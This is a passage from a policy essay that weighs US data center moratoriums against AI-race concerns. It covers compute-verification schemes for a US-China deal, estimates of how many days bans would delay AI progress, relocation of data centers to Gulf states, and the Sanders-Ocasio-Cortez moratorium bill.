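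Plan A deliberately puts American data centers within China's reach, which is what Aschenbrenner worries about. Whether this seems reasonable or absurd depends on whether one expects the deal to happen, because without it, putting data centers near China only makes them vulnerable.

### How each country would check the other

Both designs depend on each side being able to verify that the other is keeping the agreement. They focus on compute because it is easier to inspect than ideas. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have enough for frontier training. It says inspectors can probably check, now or in the near future, how much compute a country has, roughly where it is, and how much goes to training.

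The process starts with counting chips. A handful of companies design them, including Nvidia in the United States and Huawei in China, and a few factories make them, so inspectors could record new chips as they leave. Older chips are harder to find, but most are in enormous buildings that use as much electricity as a power station produces, and inspectors should be able to trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*.

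Smuggling makes chips harder to count. American export controls have encouraged people to bring chips into China secretly, so the Chinese government may not know where all of them are. Kokotajlo worries that China could sincerely want a deal but be unable to prove that it had no hidden chips. He says that, for verification, it is more important for the Chinese government to know where China's chips are than for the American government to know. He would either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them.

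After the count, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody used the declared chips for forbidden training. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running one, so if inspectors removed the fast connections between racks of chips and limited the rest, the data center could still serve customers but would struggle to train a large model. Inspectors could also record the data center's traffic and recompute a random sample of the answers in it to check that an approved model had produced them. Even a small sample would probably catch large-scale cheating.

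Both techniques need more work. Researchers are developing ways to train with less communication, and recomputing someone's traffic could reveal trade secrets or private conversations. The blurred boundary between training and inference also makes inspection harder. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, thinks workable methods exist for some kinds of agreement but expects severe political resistance to detailed inspection of mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. He recommends investing in verification early, since cheaper and less intrusive methods would make governments more willing to sign. The United States could make that investment without slowing AI development.

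The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors miss would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage, but *Additional research for Plan A* says that members of the team had different intuitions about this and remain quite uncertain. Some people think a small hidden stock could produce superintelligence in two years. Kokotajlo replies that, if so, today's companies could do it in a few months with their far larger stock, and the world should be even more frightened of the present race. That is a good reason to want a deal urgently, but it doesn't show that the deal would work. Ordinary computers are less of a worry. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the world's phones and computers, which nobody could assemble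 in secret.

Even with good inspections, the two governments would still have to decide what to allow. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A contains only half of a deal, because it explains how to make compute visible but has no procedure for making that decision. Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause* (2026) reprinted similar questions that the policy analyst Dean Ball had put to pause advocates generally. He asked what the two countries would have to achieve before the pause could end, and what would happen if only one of them thought they had achieved it. He also asked whether the United States would have to stop its investors from funding data centers in third countries, or take away its AI researchers' passports.

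### The distance from a treaty to a building ban

Neither design requires America to stop construction first. The draft from MIRI's researchers restricts training and research, so a data center that runs existing models for customers could stay open. Plan A would have both countries build data centers on an enormous scale. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Opponents of data centers can support either agreement, but neither contains the halt to American construction that they want.

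Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, makes this criticism in a single remark. He reports that Kokotajlo intends the plan as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician suggests a data center ban, he advises Astral Codex Ten readers to ask, "does this person have a vision for where all of this ends up?" He gives the same advice about politicians who want to gut safety regulation to compete with China. His complaint, which also applies to the race objection, is that a ban alone doesn't settle what should happen next. He doesn't argue that a ban would hand China the lead.

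Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote Plan A, makes an argument that gives the campaigners more support. He argues that building more data centers during a deal is wise only if all three of these conditions hold: faster progress brings large benefits, verification is reliable, and the mechanism for destroying the new compute would work. An opponent of data centers could point out that there is currently no verification and no such mechanism, and conclude that the world should enter negotiations with as little compute as possible. But Larsen was considering limits on both countries, and a moratorium would reduce only the American share.

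In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, someone who had worked on the scenario at Lightcone, an organization that helped produce it, preferred a version closer to what the campaigners want. It would heavily restrict the supply of compute instead of "building tons of datacenters", and the restrictions alone might gain 15 to 30 years. This version, too, would be part of an international policy.

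The export restrictions in the Sanders bill could influence other countries' behavior, because a government could in principle regain access to American computing infrastructure by adopting similar safeguards. China has less to gain from this than most countries, because American export controls already keep many of the best chips from it. Purser, writing in Asterisk, adds that long-lasting controls encourage countries like China to make do with fewer chips and develop their own, so the offer of access becomes less attractive every year.

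Other domestic measures would fit more easily into a later agreement than a building ban would. The think tank IFP proposes "pacing", under which the government would set thresholds for risky automation of AI research. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move chips and staff to serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. Kokotajlo's rule about compute budgets works in a similar way. Both would require officials to learn what companies do with their chips, which a treaty's inspectors would also need to know. The United States could also relax either measure quickly if China refused to respond. Officials would learn nothing about training from a building ban, and its effects would take much longer to reverse.

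Congress could still make a moratorium part of a reciprocal strategy. The moratorium might begin with an offer to China and lapse after a fixed period unless China accepted comparable limits, an approach close to the conditional steps Krueger describes. Neither the Sanders bill nor a township's ban contains such an offer.

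## How much would blocked data centers slow American AI?

Andy Masley doubts that blocking data centers would noticeably hold back American developers, an assumption common both among people who fear losing the race and among people who want to slow it. Masley writes mainly to correct exaggerated claims about AI's water and energy use, but he is also very worried about advanced AI. People often ask him why he doesn't let the exaggerations pass, since they might help slow it down. In 2026 he answered that campaigns against data centers are probably neutral or somewhat harmful for safety, though he calls his answer speculative.

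Masley argues that training sites mostly need power and empty land, and that America would have a lot of both even if most states banned data centers. Power is scarcer than land, but other counties usually want a project that one has turned away. Companies mostly move on without a fight and spend little on countering the backlash, which suggests to him that the backlash doesn't worry them much. The economist Allison Schrager, in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums — and Slower Growth*, calls a state's control over data centers "largely an illusion" because another state will build them. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* also describes developers moving to neighboring districts after a refusal, including one project that crossed the state line from Memphis.

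Masley also thinks campaigners are blocking the wrong data centers. He estimates that frontier training happens at maybe a dozen campuses, mostly far from large numbers of angry neighbors, and he knows of none that has been blocked. In his view, the blocked data centers would mainly have done inference, so losing them makes AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users without stopping the training runs he fears. The public would also have less experience of what the models can do, just as the models become more dangerous.

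### Which projects campaigners have stopped

Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) found that developers canceled at least $260 billion of data center investment in the first nine months of the year after sustained local opposition, about half of it in the last three. The true total is probably higher, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. The largest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI during the year. These figures don't show that opposition cut the year's construction by a third, because developers would have spread spending on the canceled projects over several years and would never have built many of them even without opposition.

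Other trackers give smaller figures. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted in the third quarter at $64 billion, half of Heatmap's figure. The climate company Relae counted 16 projects stopped by community opposition that quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*, 2026). Data Center Watch counted 45 blocked or delayed projects, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, down from 75 projects in the first (TechSpot, *AI data center boom hits growing resistance*, 2026).

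Most of the canceled projects seem to have been speculative. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a 2026 analysis by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that nearly all of them had neither equipment on order nor an agreement to connect to the grid. Developers announce far more than anyone will build. In April 2026, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, was assessing requests from large users for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand, and SemiAnalysis regards 311 gigawatts of that as phantom demand. Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026) found that cancellations typically come while developers are still acquiring land or seeking planning approval. In the cases it described from early 2026, nobody had yet invested in anything physical.

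Over six months, SemiAnalysis made a change of only about 1% to its forecast of the capacity that the largest cloud companies will have built for themselves in North America by the end of 2026. Its forecast for capacity in other companies' buildings changed by less than 5%. The firm was replying to claims based on research by Sightline Climate, which had warned that up to half of the data center projects due in 2026 could be late, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). SemiAnalysis sells the forecasts it cites, so it has an interest in defending them. A stable forecast for 2026 is also weak evidence about later years. SemiAnalysis says a data center can take more than four years from land purchase to delivery, so one that a town refused in 2026 might not have opened until 2030.

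Advanced projects with rich backers are harder to stop. Officials in Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 residents, voted to reject a data center backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, and the township settled and let the project go ahead, according to Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*. Fortune (2026) put the project's cost at $16 billion. Companies evidently fight for some sites, contrary to Masley's impression, but they don't always win. For example, QTS, a developer owned by the investment firm Blackstone, lost its planned Digital Gateway project in Virginia. Hsiao (2026), in *AI's bottleneck has shifted from chips to infrastructure*, takes this as a sign that land, power and community support may now matter as much as chips.

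The best counterexample to Masley is probably Project Jupiter in New Mexico, an Oracle campus in OpenAI's Stargate data center program. The developers planned to power it with gas turbines on site. State regulators received about 7,155 comments on the plan and ordered a public hearing. Oracle then switched to fuel cells, but these also needed gas, and the state refused to let the pipeline cross state land. In May 2026, federal regulators opened a formal review and demanded alternative routes. Oracle told investors in June that it would deliver capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the first power in 2029. Permits and the pipeline caused much of this delay, though organized opposition "slowed every step along the way". Masley may still be right about the campuses that train frontier models today, but a future one could be vulnerable to opposition.

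### From lost buildings to lost days

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, estimates that a one-year state ban on data centers would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley cites this estimate without giving the calculation behind it. The only assumption he mentions is that nobody builds the blocked data centers elsewhere. He considers that unrealistic, so he presumably expects an even shorter delay.

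A simple model shows what else the estimate requires. Suppose American compute normally grows by a factor of g in a year, and a ban removes a fraction f of that year's additions. If compute starts the year at 1, it ends at 1 + (1 − f)(g − 1) instead of g. The delay is the time that normal growth would need to close the gap:

delay in years = log[g / (1 + (1 − f)(g − 1))] / log g

If compute doubles every 12 months, removing 1% of a year's additions leaves 1.99 times the starting compute instead of 2 times. Normal growth closes that gap in about 2.6 days. Removing all the additions leaves compute where it started, a year behind.

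On these assumptions, a delay of 5 to 10 hours means losing about 0.08% to 0.16% of the year's additions. That is roughly 30 to 60 megawatts of the 38 gigawatts due online in 2027, much less than the 300-megawatt project that residents opposed in Lysander. Blocking data centers in a state that would have received one-fiftieth of the country's new compute could delay the total by more than five days. Narayanan may have had in mind a state where companies build very little, or assumed that progress depends only weakly on compute. His estimate is plausible for Maine, where SemiAnalysis found less than 5 megawatts planned. For Texas or Virginia, it would require large downward adjustments that Masley doesn't explain.

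The growth rate makes surprisingly little difference. S&P Global expects the power demand of American data centers to reach 82.3 gigawatts in 2026, up 28% in a year, which means doubling about every 34 months. AI compute is growing faster than that, because AI is taking a larger share of data centers and newer chips do more with the same electricity. A high figure is the most growth Plan A would allow, which is fourfold a year, or doubling every six months. The current rate for AI compute probably lies between these two.

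| Share of one year's new compute lost | Delay if compute grows 28% a year | Delay if it doubles every 12 months | Delay if it doubles every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.2 days | 2.6 days | 2.0 days |
| 20% | 66 days | 55 days | 43 days |
| 50% | 171 days | 151 days | 124 days |
| 100% | 365 days | 365 days | 365 days |

The delay stays the same length only if compute keeps growing at the old percentage rate from its lower level. If companies instead install as many chips the following year as they had planned, the missing chips become a smaller share of the total. If compute doubles every year, a 2.6-day delay would shrink to about 1.3 days by the end of that year. It would disappear if companies also installed the missing chips.

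A delay in compute also causes a shorter delay in capability, because developers keep finding methods that get more out of each chip. If these methods double a chip's useful output every year while the amount of compute also doubles, developers' effective compute doubles every six months. They would then make up the 1% loss in 1.3 days instead of 2.6, and a complete one-year freeze would put them six months behind instead of twelve. The real delay would be somewhat longer than this, because researchers need chips to test new methods.

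National totals can also understate the effect of blocking data centers. An AI company that loses the campus it was counting on for its next large training run might have to wait many months, even if total American compute hardly changes. Stopping a few such campuses would therefore slow frontier training more than blocking the same number of megawatts at random. Local campaigns don't choose their targets that way, since people oppose whatever a developer proposes near them.

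### Local refusals, large states and a national halt

Scattered local refusals probably delay American developers by days. In the extreme case, all $260 billion in Heatmap's count would have bought compute in 2026 and nobody replaced any of it. That is about a third of the year's spending, so if total compute doubles every year, the delay would be about three months. If only a tenth of the money was for projects that developers would have finished and did not replace, the delay would be about nine days. The tenth is an assumption, but it fits the evidence about speculative projects much better than the extreme case does.

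Bans in several large states could cause a delay of weeks or months. If those states would have received 40% of the year's new compute, and developers found room for half of it elsewhere in time, the loss of the other 20% would put compute about 55 days behind schedule. Moving a project also becomes harder as bans spread, because the states that still allow data centers have limited spare power and their residents may become less welcoming.

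Texas provided a partial test on 3 August 2026, when Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals for data centers to connect to the grid until the state had audited them (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026). The audit was to cover up to 300 projects (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*, 2026), and ERCOT expected to finish by December. By 18 November, state environmental regulators had resumed reviewing data center permits (Rains, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, 2026).

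If Texas were due to receive a fifth of America's new compute and every project there opened three and a half months late, the national total would be about three weeks behind schedule. The actual effect is probably much smaller, because many of the projects were years from opening and some would never have opened. An audit could help serious developers by removing speculative applications. SemiAnalysis reports that such applications had already slowed after Texas began requiring proof of control over the site and a study fee of at least $100,000.

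A national moratorium would be very different, because developers could not escape it by moving to another state. Existing data centers would still keep running, and companies could replace their old chips with better ones, so Koopman and Frazier overstate the effect when they argue against the Sanders bill, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, that "Pausing data centers is pausing AI." If Congress let builders finish the sites they had started, a moratorium might cause no shortage for a year or more, since construction typically takes 12 to 18 months, according to Axios. If compute would otherwise double every year, it would fall about five months behind if the moratorium eventually removed half of one year's additions, and about nine months behind if it removed 80%.

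Masley accepts that a national moratorium could matter. He says the simplest way he could be "really wrong" is if the local campaigns led to one, along with strict export controls to limit China's ability to catch up. He thinks that combination might be good policy, but doesn't think the campaigns are worthwhile without it.

### Whether the costs and benefits can come apart

If China's pace does not change, each day that a ban delays American AI lets China gain at most a day on the United States, and gives the world at most one more day before American developers reach a dangerous capability. A campaigner who argues that blocking a few data centers will hardly affect the race must therefore accept that it will hardly postpone superintelligence either. A national moratorium that gave safety researchers nine more months could also shorten the American lead by up to nine months.

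A moratorium that hampered inference but not training would be bad policy in the eyes of almost everyone in the debate. Customers would lose useful services and companies would lose revenue, but those companies would develop dangerous models just as soon. China would not gain ground in developing the most advanced models, though its businesses might start to use AI more widely than American ones.

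A shortage of chips would force AI developers to choose between serving customers and running the models that help with their research. If Kokotajlo's guess is right that research and training take about half of their compute, they could favor research for a while by serving fewer customers. But they probably couldn't do this for long, because they would risk losing customers to competitors, and revenue from customers helps pay for the next training run.

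Blocking data centers could also push companies to rebuild that capacity in an authoritarian country, which would put it outside American jurisdiction without slowing anyone's AI development.

The political effects of blocking data centers don't depend on how many megawatts are blocked. Masley worries that voters will treat a data center ban as the toughest position on AI and rules for the models as a favor to the industry. A politician who has backed a moratorium may feel no need to back anything else. He also cites a Heatmap poll that asked opponents of data centers to explain their reasons in their own words, and very few gave reasons that sounded like AI safety. And he fears that pressure on large sites could spread compute across smaller buildings, which would make training runs harder to find and complicate the inspections a treaty would need.

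These harms could be serious even if the delay were only a few hours. The political benefits could also be large if campaigners who met over a local project later supported a treaty. Masley says he doesn't know how voters will react, and the polling he cites measures what opponents think now, before anyone has tried very hard to interest them in superintelligence. When a local project is refused, the effect on opponents' later politics may well matter more than the few days of compute lost.

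## Where would the computing be built instead?

A developer that loses one American site can usually find another, so a local refusal seldom sends computing abroad. But a national halt would rule out every state. Nvidia would still sell chips, AI companies would still want to use them, and any country with spare electricity could offer to house them. People who raise the race objection worry most about the Persian Gulf monarchies, which have money and energy and are already building large data centers with American companies.

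The two halves of the objection, that the American lead would shrink and that Gulf rulers would get the chips, partly exclude each other. If an American company rebuilds a blocked data center in Abu Dhabi and uses it as planned, American developers lose little compute and China gains little ground. If nobody rebuilds it, the American lead may shrink, but no Gulf ruler gets the chips. A critic can reasonably fear some of each, but the same gigawatt can't be both lost and rebuilt in the Gulf.

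### What makes a location attractive

Companies building in the Gulf probably care more about how soon they can get power than about its price, though cheap electricity is the usual explanation. *Resolved*, from the debate-coaching site debatearguments, puts the price there at 5 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, below the American average. A one-gigawatt data center running all year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours, so a price 3 cents lower would save about $260 million a year. That is small next to the $30 billion that the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi is due to cost.

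Gulf governments can also pay for much of the construction. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) launched MGX, a $100 billion vehicle for investing in AI, according to *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund has about $900 billion but now wants its companies to rely on it less. Humain, the Saudi state's AI company, is therefore looking for outside investors.

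Distance matters less for AI than for many online services. A signal in optical fiber takes about a tenth of a second to travel from New York to Abu Dhabi and back. Someone playing a video game would notice that delay, but a chatbot often takes several seconds to answer anyway, and a training run has no users waiting for it. Some work still has to stay in the United States because it is secret or the law requires it.

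Companies need permission under American export controls to take their chips abroad, so they can move large amounts of computing to the Gulf only while officials in Washington allow it. They also have to trust the host country's courts, police and air defenses.

Data centers blocked in the United States could also be built in other democracies, although the grids around Dublin and Frankfurt are already short of power. Some companies plan to put data centers in orbit. The startup Starcloud sent one Nvidia chip into space in November 2025, but debatearguments concedes that the economics of orbital data centers are still marginal.

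### Gulf data centers at the end of 2026

The largest project is the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which the two governments announced in May 2025 with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) called it the largest such deployment outside the United States. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

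G42 is building the first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, in partnership with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it. By early December 2026, G42's subsidiary Khazna had finished two buildings that will supply the first 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* that Khazna was also about to deliver a 100-megawatt data center in Ajman, another emirate.

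In return for advanced chips, the UAE agreed to American conditions that it cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States. In July 2026, the Commerce Department loosened its controls so that the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, Amazon and xAI, no longer need a license for each purchase of AI chips. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the department justified the change partly by citing the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the United States. G42's exemption lasts until 2027 unless the company changes its structure, and its executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

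Saudi Arabia is further behind. Humain, which the Public Investment Fund set up in May 2025, wants 1.9 gigawatts of AI capacity by 2030 and more than 6 gigawatts by 2034. The kingdom's data centers totaled 467 megawatts in early 2026. In October, Humain invited bids to build a 100-megawatt site in Riyadh, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). The same month, it announced up to 84 megawatts of additional Nvidia capacity, including 50 for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Martin (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* that another Saudi company, DataVolt, is building a $1 billion data center in the new city of NEOM to sell compute abroad. Saudi Arabia lacks the UAE's favorable export status, and Humain hopes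 outside investors will help it get a similar arrangement.

These projects are small by American standards. The 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi equal about half of one percent of the 38 gigawatts due online in the United States in 2027. Even if G42 finished its whole 5-gigawatt campus and Humain met its 2030 target, their combined 6.9 gigawatts would match only nine or ten weeks of American construction at the 2027 rate. The Gulf could therefore take the projects that American towns refuse, although those can usually move to another American town. If a national moratorium stopped construction, most of the blocked projects couldn't move to the Gulf, at least for several years.

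The existing Gulf projects also don't show that American bans push companies abroad. The two governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus before most of the bans existed. debatearguments cites a *Foreign Policy* argument that shortages of power and capital already limit construction in the United States, so data centers in allied Gulf states add to Western capacity instead of replacing American sites.

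### What the Iran war showed

Technology companies had treated the Gulf as a safe place to invest. In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran also claimed to have damaged an Oracle data center in the UAE, which the Emirati government denied. Iran then released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The campus is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also been attacked.

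Emirati officials have since been revising their plans. Sources told Reuters that the later phases would probably be split among several data centers around the country instead of built on a single campus. Officials were considering underground buildings, interceptors for drones and missiles, and sites inside mountains for military data. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Humain said the war had not delayed its schedule.

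The attacks revealed a danger that has little to do with whether the host is authoritarian, since a loyal ally with a hostile neighbor can also lose a data center. The attacks also make relocation less likely, because insurers and lenders will presumably charge more for a site that Iran has threatened. But companies facing a national ban at home would have fewer alternatives and might accept risks they would otherwise avoid.

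### Who controls a data center abroad

A data center can be subject to both the government of the country where it stands and the home government of the company that operates it. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often the United States would have some say over computing abroad because an American company operates it. They searched public sources on 193 countries and found 775 existing or planned data center projects outside the United States, with investments of about $360 billion.

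American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these included many of the largest and accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects described as being for AI, the American share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies working outside China operated about 1% of the total investment and almost none of the AI investment. Richardson and colleagues combined their results with an estimate that 54% of the world's compute is in the United States. If American companies operate 48% of the remaining 46%, the United States has some legal authority over about 76% of the total.

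That figure is rough because it assumes that a dollar of investment buys the same amount of compute everywhere, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment. Information about Chinese projects is particularly scarce. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Abu Dhabi agreement and the founding of Humain. Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim is not the same as control. The Emirati government, for example, could send soldiers to a data center in Abu Dhabi to enforce an order that conflicts with an American court's.

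Still, the study is a good reason not to treat every foreign data center as a loss to China. When Oracle, an American company, runs a site in Abu Dhabi, it decides which customers and models to accept, American officials can give it orders, and the site depends on American suppliers for new chips. When G42 or Humain runs the site, American officials lose their authority over the operator but can still withhold chips. A site run by a Chinese company on Chinese chips would be largely beyond American influence, and Beijing could order the company to hand over data or give priority to Chinese developers. A moratorium would strengthen China most if it led to more sites like this.

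### What a host government could do

In the most extreme case, the host government could seize the equipment. Humain's 84-megawatt expansion would contain about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At that ratio, the first 200 megawatts in Abu Dhabi would hold about 64,000 chips, which could be enough for a serious training run. But if the Emirati government seized them, it would lose access to new chips, spare parts and software support. The United States could also freeze Emirati investments in the US, which the Commerce Department values at more than $1 trillion.

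Those deterrents are strong in ordinary circumstances. They would be weaker if superintelligence seemed only months away, because a ruler who expected it to decide the future might not care about next year's chips. People who fear superintelligence expect such a moment, so they have reason to worry about seizure even if investors don't.

A host country could also demand access without taking over the site. Its courts could order the operator to hand over a customer's data, or its ministries could insist on reserved capacity. Larry Ellison of Oracle has said Stargate UAE will be able to connect every Emirati government agency to the most advanced models, so the state will be an important customer as well as the host. The operator might find it hard to refuse the state a request it would reject from any other customer.

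Stealing model weights would be quieter. Any site that runs a model needs a copy of its weights, so a data center used only for inference is still a target. Companies can keep the weights encrypted most of the time, but a government that controls the building and can pressure the staff has many chances to get around that protection. It could keep a stolen model for itself or trade it to China, and the owner might never find out. Spies can also steal weights from data centers in Texas, so moving abroad increases an existing risk. A developer could limit that extra risk by keeping its best models at home, though the foreign site would then be less useful for frontier work.

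The host government's bargaining power seems the most likely problem, because using it requires no hostile act. Humain's chief executive says the company's planned venture fund will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centers or employ people in the kingdom. OpenAI signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi in 2026, while investment funds in the region reportedly discussed joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). A company that depends on one government for both money and compute will be reluctant to offend it.

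American officials may face similar pressures. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), the July rule also promised favorable treatment for chip exports involving MGX, which had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency linked to President Trump's family. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify about the rule and its risks to national security. The conditions offer less protection if hosts can influence the officials who set them.

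### The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill

The main proposal for a national halt, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* before the US Congress, is meant to prevent relocation. It covers a site of any size if the owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill doesn't define. It also covers a site above 20 megawatts, even without proof of such use, if the site can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid. Those features are typical of AI data centers and less common in ordinary ones.

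The halt would apply to upgrades as well as new buildings, so developers probably couldn't replace old chips with better ones. Work already under way could not "proceed", even at half-finished sites, which makes the halt much stricter than a moratorium that lets builders finish what they have started. American compute would almost stop growing on the day the bill became law, and it would fall nearly a year behind for each year the halt lasted.

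The bill sets no end date. Congress would first have to pass laws that meet three sets of conditions:

- Federal officials review and approve AI products before release, to make sure that they are safe and do not threaten "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the gains from AI, and government policies prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment. They get no subsidies, create union jobs, and need the consent of the communities they affect.

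One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. debatearguments compares this to California's decades-old ban on new nuclear plants, which remains in force until the federal government has a way to dispose of the waste. A long halt would also invite lawsuits. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that a temporary building moratorium does not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, but it advised special skepticism toward any lasting more than a year.

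For someone worried about superintelligence, the first condition has a serious gap. It requires approval before a company releases a product, but a model could become dangerous during training or while the company uses it internally. The Energy Department could inspect data centers and would publish quarterly reports on their electricity, water, noise and jobs. Those reports would give a rough idea of each site's compute, but companies would not have to report what they were training.

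### How section 4 would stop companies from moving abroad

Section 4 would require the Commerce Department to block exports of AI data center hardware to any country without laws comparable to those Congress must pass to end the moratorium. The ban covers chips, servers, networking equipment and storage, and it also applies to resale between foreign countries and transfers within a country. A company could not escape the moratorium by sending its chips to Abu Dhabi, because the UAE would lose its supply the same day. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says this would "stop a global race" to build AI that destroys jobs or the planet.

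American companies are important enough suppliers for this to be a real threat. In every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could identify the chips, at least some were American designs. The same dependence makes section 4 a reward for reciprocity, giving even a government that didn't share Sanders's fears a reason to regulate AI.

But a country earns the reward by passing safety, labor and environmental laws, and it doesn't have to stop construction. If Canada passed comparable laws while Congress was still arguing, it could import American chips and build as many data centers as it liked while construction in the United States remained halted. Companies would then have a strong reason to relocate there. Someone who mainly fears authoritarian hosts might consider this a good result, since the computing would go to countries with strict rules. But for someone who wants less frontier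 training anywhere, section 4 would be a large loophole in the moratorium.

It also gives China little reason to cooperate, because passing the required laws would not lift the separate controls on chip sales to Chinese companies.

### Problems with the export ban

Officials would have to decide which foreign laws are comparable. The UAE could issue a decree on AI safety within weeks, though it would struggle to match the bill's demands for union jobs and local consent. A commerce secretary who valued Emirati help against Iran might overlook the difference, while a stricter one might find that almost no country qualified.

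Chips already abroad would be harder to control. A foreign data center could keep using the ones it has, and smugglers would have more customers. debatearguments points out that foreign companies could build data centers and rent them to American developers. Section 4 would deny those companies new American hardware, but it wouldn't stop American developers from renting whatever computing capacity the companies managed to assemble.

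Foreign chipmakers would gain most from a long ban. Gulf states that could no longer buy from Nvidia would have good reason to approach Huawei, and the UAE would have little reason to keep its promise to cut AI ties with China after the United States had broken its own commitments. How much Huawei could supply depends on how many chips China can make beyond its own needs. If China has very few to spare, section 4 would mostly reduce AI construction worldwide, but if it has many, the ban could lead to more of the Chinese-run data centers abroad that Richardson and colleagues found to be rare.

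Allies such as Japan, Germany and Britain would also lose access to new AI hardware unless their laws passed the American test, and they might well see that test as interference in their labor and environmental policy. They and other allies could retaliate. Nvidia depends on factories in Taiwan and memory chips from South Korea, and those factories need Dutch machines. Exempting allies would reduce the anger, but it would also let American companies move their computing to those countries.

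### The bill's prospects

The bill had little support before the midterm elections. The Senate version had no cosponsors in April, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), and the House version had nine when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it on 24 June. A week later, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that a House committee preparing to vote on data center legislation was not considering a moratorium.

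Democrats then won control of both chambers in November. Two weeks after the election, Representative Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, joined other current and incoming members outside the Capitol to urge the bill's passage (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on one of the two committees that received the House bill, has also supported a moratorium (Edwards, *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*, 2026).

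A national moratorium on data centers has at least one prominent Republican supporter, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri. But in Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), the economist Matt Hasan warned against confusing lawmakers who want data centers to pay their own costs with those who would stop construction nationwide.

The current bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. President Trump would almost certainly veto a national halt, since he demanded that New York reverse a much narrower order. His interior secretary, Doug Burgum, has compared a national halt to waving a "surrender flag" to China. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so unless Trump changes his mind, a national moratorium probably has to wait for a new president in 2029.

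Congress might also drop section 4 to win votes. A construction halt without the export ban would be the version most likely to send computing to the Gulf, so someone who supports the Sanders bill because it prevents relocation would have good reason to oppose that version. Edwards describes rival bills that would make large data centers pay for the grid capacity they need or keep new ones off the grid. Those measures address voters' complaints about electricity bills without starting a trade dispute with allies.

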